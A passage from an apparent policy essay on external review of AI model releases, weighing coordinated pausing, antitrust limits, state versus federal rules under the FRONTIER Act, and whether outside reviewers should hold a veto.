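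Meta's board has made more than 200 binding decisions and over 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations at least in part. This is some evidence that a company will accept outside decisions it dislikes. But Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post within minutes, while a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. An AI board would therefore have to make many of its decisions before release, and Meta's board hasn't been tested at the pace that would require.

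### Pausing together and reviewing across borders

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called *coordinated pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. Everyone resumes only after putting adequate safeguards in place. The developers could do this voluntarily, under a signed agreement, through a common auditor, or under a legal duty.

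The scheme addresses the risk that one developer will release a model that others have judged too dangerous, but it also spreads false alarms. If five developers each test an acceptable model and wrongly fail it 20% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 67%, assuming their errors are independent. It would be sensible for a second party to check a failed test before the pause spreads.

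Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as the main legal obstacle. Competitors that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel, even if they do it for safety. A common auditor would reduce direct contact between them, but their promise to obey it would still be an agreement among competitors. A legal duty to pause seems the cleanest solution, because the developers would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

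Reviews by several governments can be too strict or too lenient, depending on what they protect. If several US states could each block a release, a developer would need approval from all of them to sell nationwide, as under a unanimity rule. No state law described here goes that far, but state audit and reporting requirements raise the same concern. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding their own requirements in these areas, while Trahan's revision would keep stricter state laws.

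At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, argued for one national approach. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objected to an earlier draft's proposal to stop state laws for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (both reported in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

A government can keep a model out of its own market, but attackers could still use the model from a country that allows it. Separate national reviews therefore protect people from dangers that cross borders only as well as the most permissive country's review does. Governments could share test results and still decide separately, but a misleading test would then mislead all of them.

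### Should outsiders have a veto?

Commercial pressure is one reason to give reviewers a veto. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom describes developers as racing to justify billions in investment while the public relies on what they choose to disclose. When a competitor is about to launch, managers who sincerely want to be careful may still find reasons to think that their model is ready. Reviewers who can only advise are least effective in these cases. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

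Giving reviewers a veto would also help them get better evidence. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A developer that needed a reviewer's approval would have a reason to provide enough time and records. This may be the most important advantage of a veto, because a reviewer without good evidence is likely to make poor decisions however much power they have.

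Critics can point to several costs:

- *Delay.* A review of 30 to 60 days is long in an industry where companies release models every few months. It could also hold up safety improvements if they count as substantial modifications. A deadline limits the damage, but somebody has to decide what happens when a reviewer misses it.
- *Capture.* A reviewer with a veto is more worth influencing than one who only gives advice. Bogen and her colleagues also warn of "regulatory moats", meaning rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Personal ties are hard to avoid: METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff and that some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.
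- *Leaks.* Wider access to an unreleased model makes theft easier. This is really an objection to deep access, since an adviser who examines the same material creates the same risk. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict copying by auditors and require them to work on the premises.
- *Thin expertise.* Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, counts only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. A developer can ignore bad advice, but it can't ignore a bad veto.
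- *Blurred responsibility.* After a disaster, the developer could blame the reviewers who approved the model, and they could blame the evidence it gave them. Liability shields make this worse. Lawmakers could keep the developer fully liable even after an approval.

The lack of expertise seems the hardest of these to fix, since nobody has measured how often current evaluators are right. It is a good argument against letting them block any release on any grounds, but a weaker one against a narrow veto over claims that someone else can check, such as whether the developer ran its required tests or whether its monitors catch planted sabotage. If a reviewer were wrong about such a claim, a second team could repeat the work and correct the error within days.

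Rejecting a veto would still leave release decisions to people whose competence hasn't been measured. Nobody has published the error rates of developers' internal teams either, and those teams decide under more commercial pressure.

### What happens when the panel is split?

In the example, a release that the five reviewers back by three votes to two has a 2.7% chance of being unacceptable.

If the panel is advisory, the developer decides what to do with that information. It should release the model if it thinks a false approval is less than 36 times as bad as a false rejection. A three-to-two vote against release raises the chance that the model is unacceptable to 31%, but a developer that considered the two errors about equally bad would still release it. An advisory panel can therefore correct a developer's mistakes about the facts, but the developer still decides how much weight to give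 each kind of error.

Publishing a report leaves the developer's power unchanged but lets other people learn of the disagreement. A hospital might then wait before using the model, an insurer might raise its premium, and an official might order the test that the two dissenters asked for. This works only if the report appears early enough and includes the dissenters' reasons. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 30 days to publish a verifier's report, so customers might already be using the model when they learned of the objections. Developers could also redact parts of the report.

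Under a binding 4-of-5 rule, the developer can't release the model if only three reviewers approve, whatever it thinks of the drawbacks. More than 97% of the releases with such a vote would be acceptable, so a binding panel needs a quick way to reconsider. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are a useful example. The secretary must state what would end the restriction and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. If the two dissenters did the same, the developer could return with evidence that it had met their conditions instead of starting the review again.
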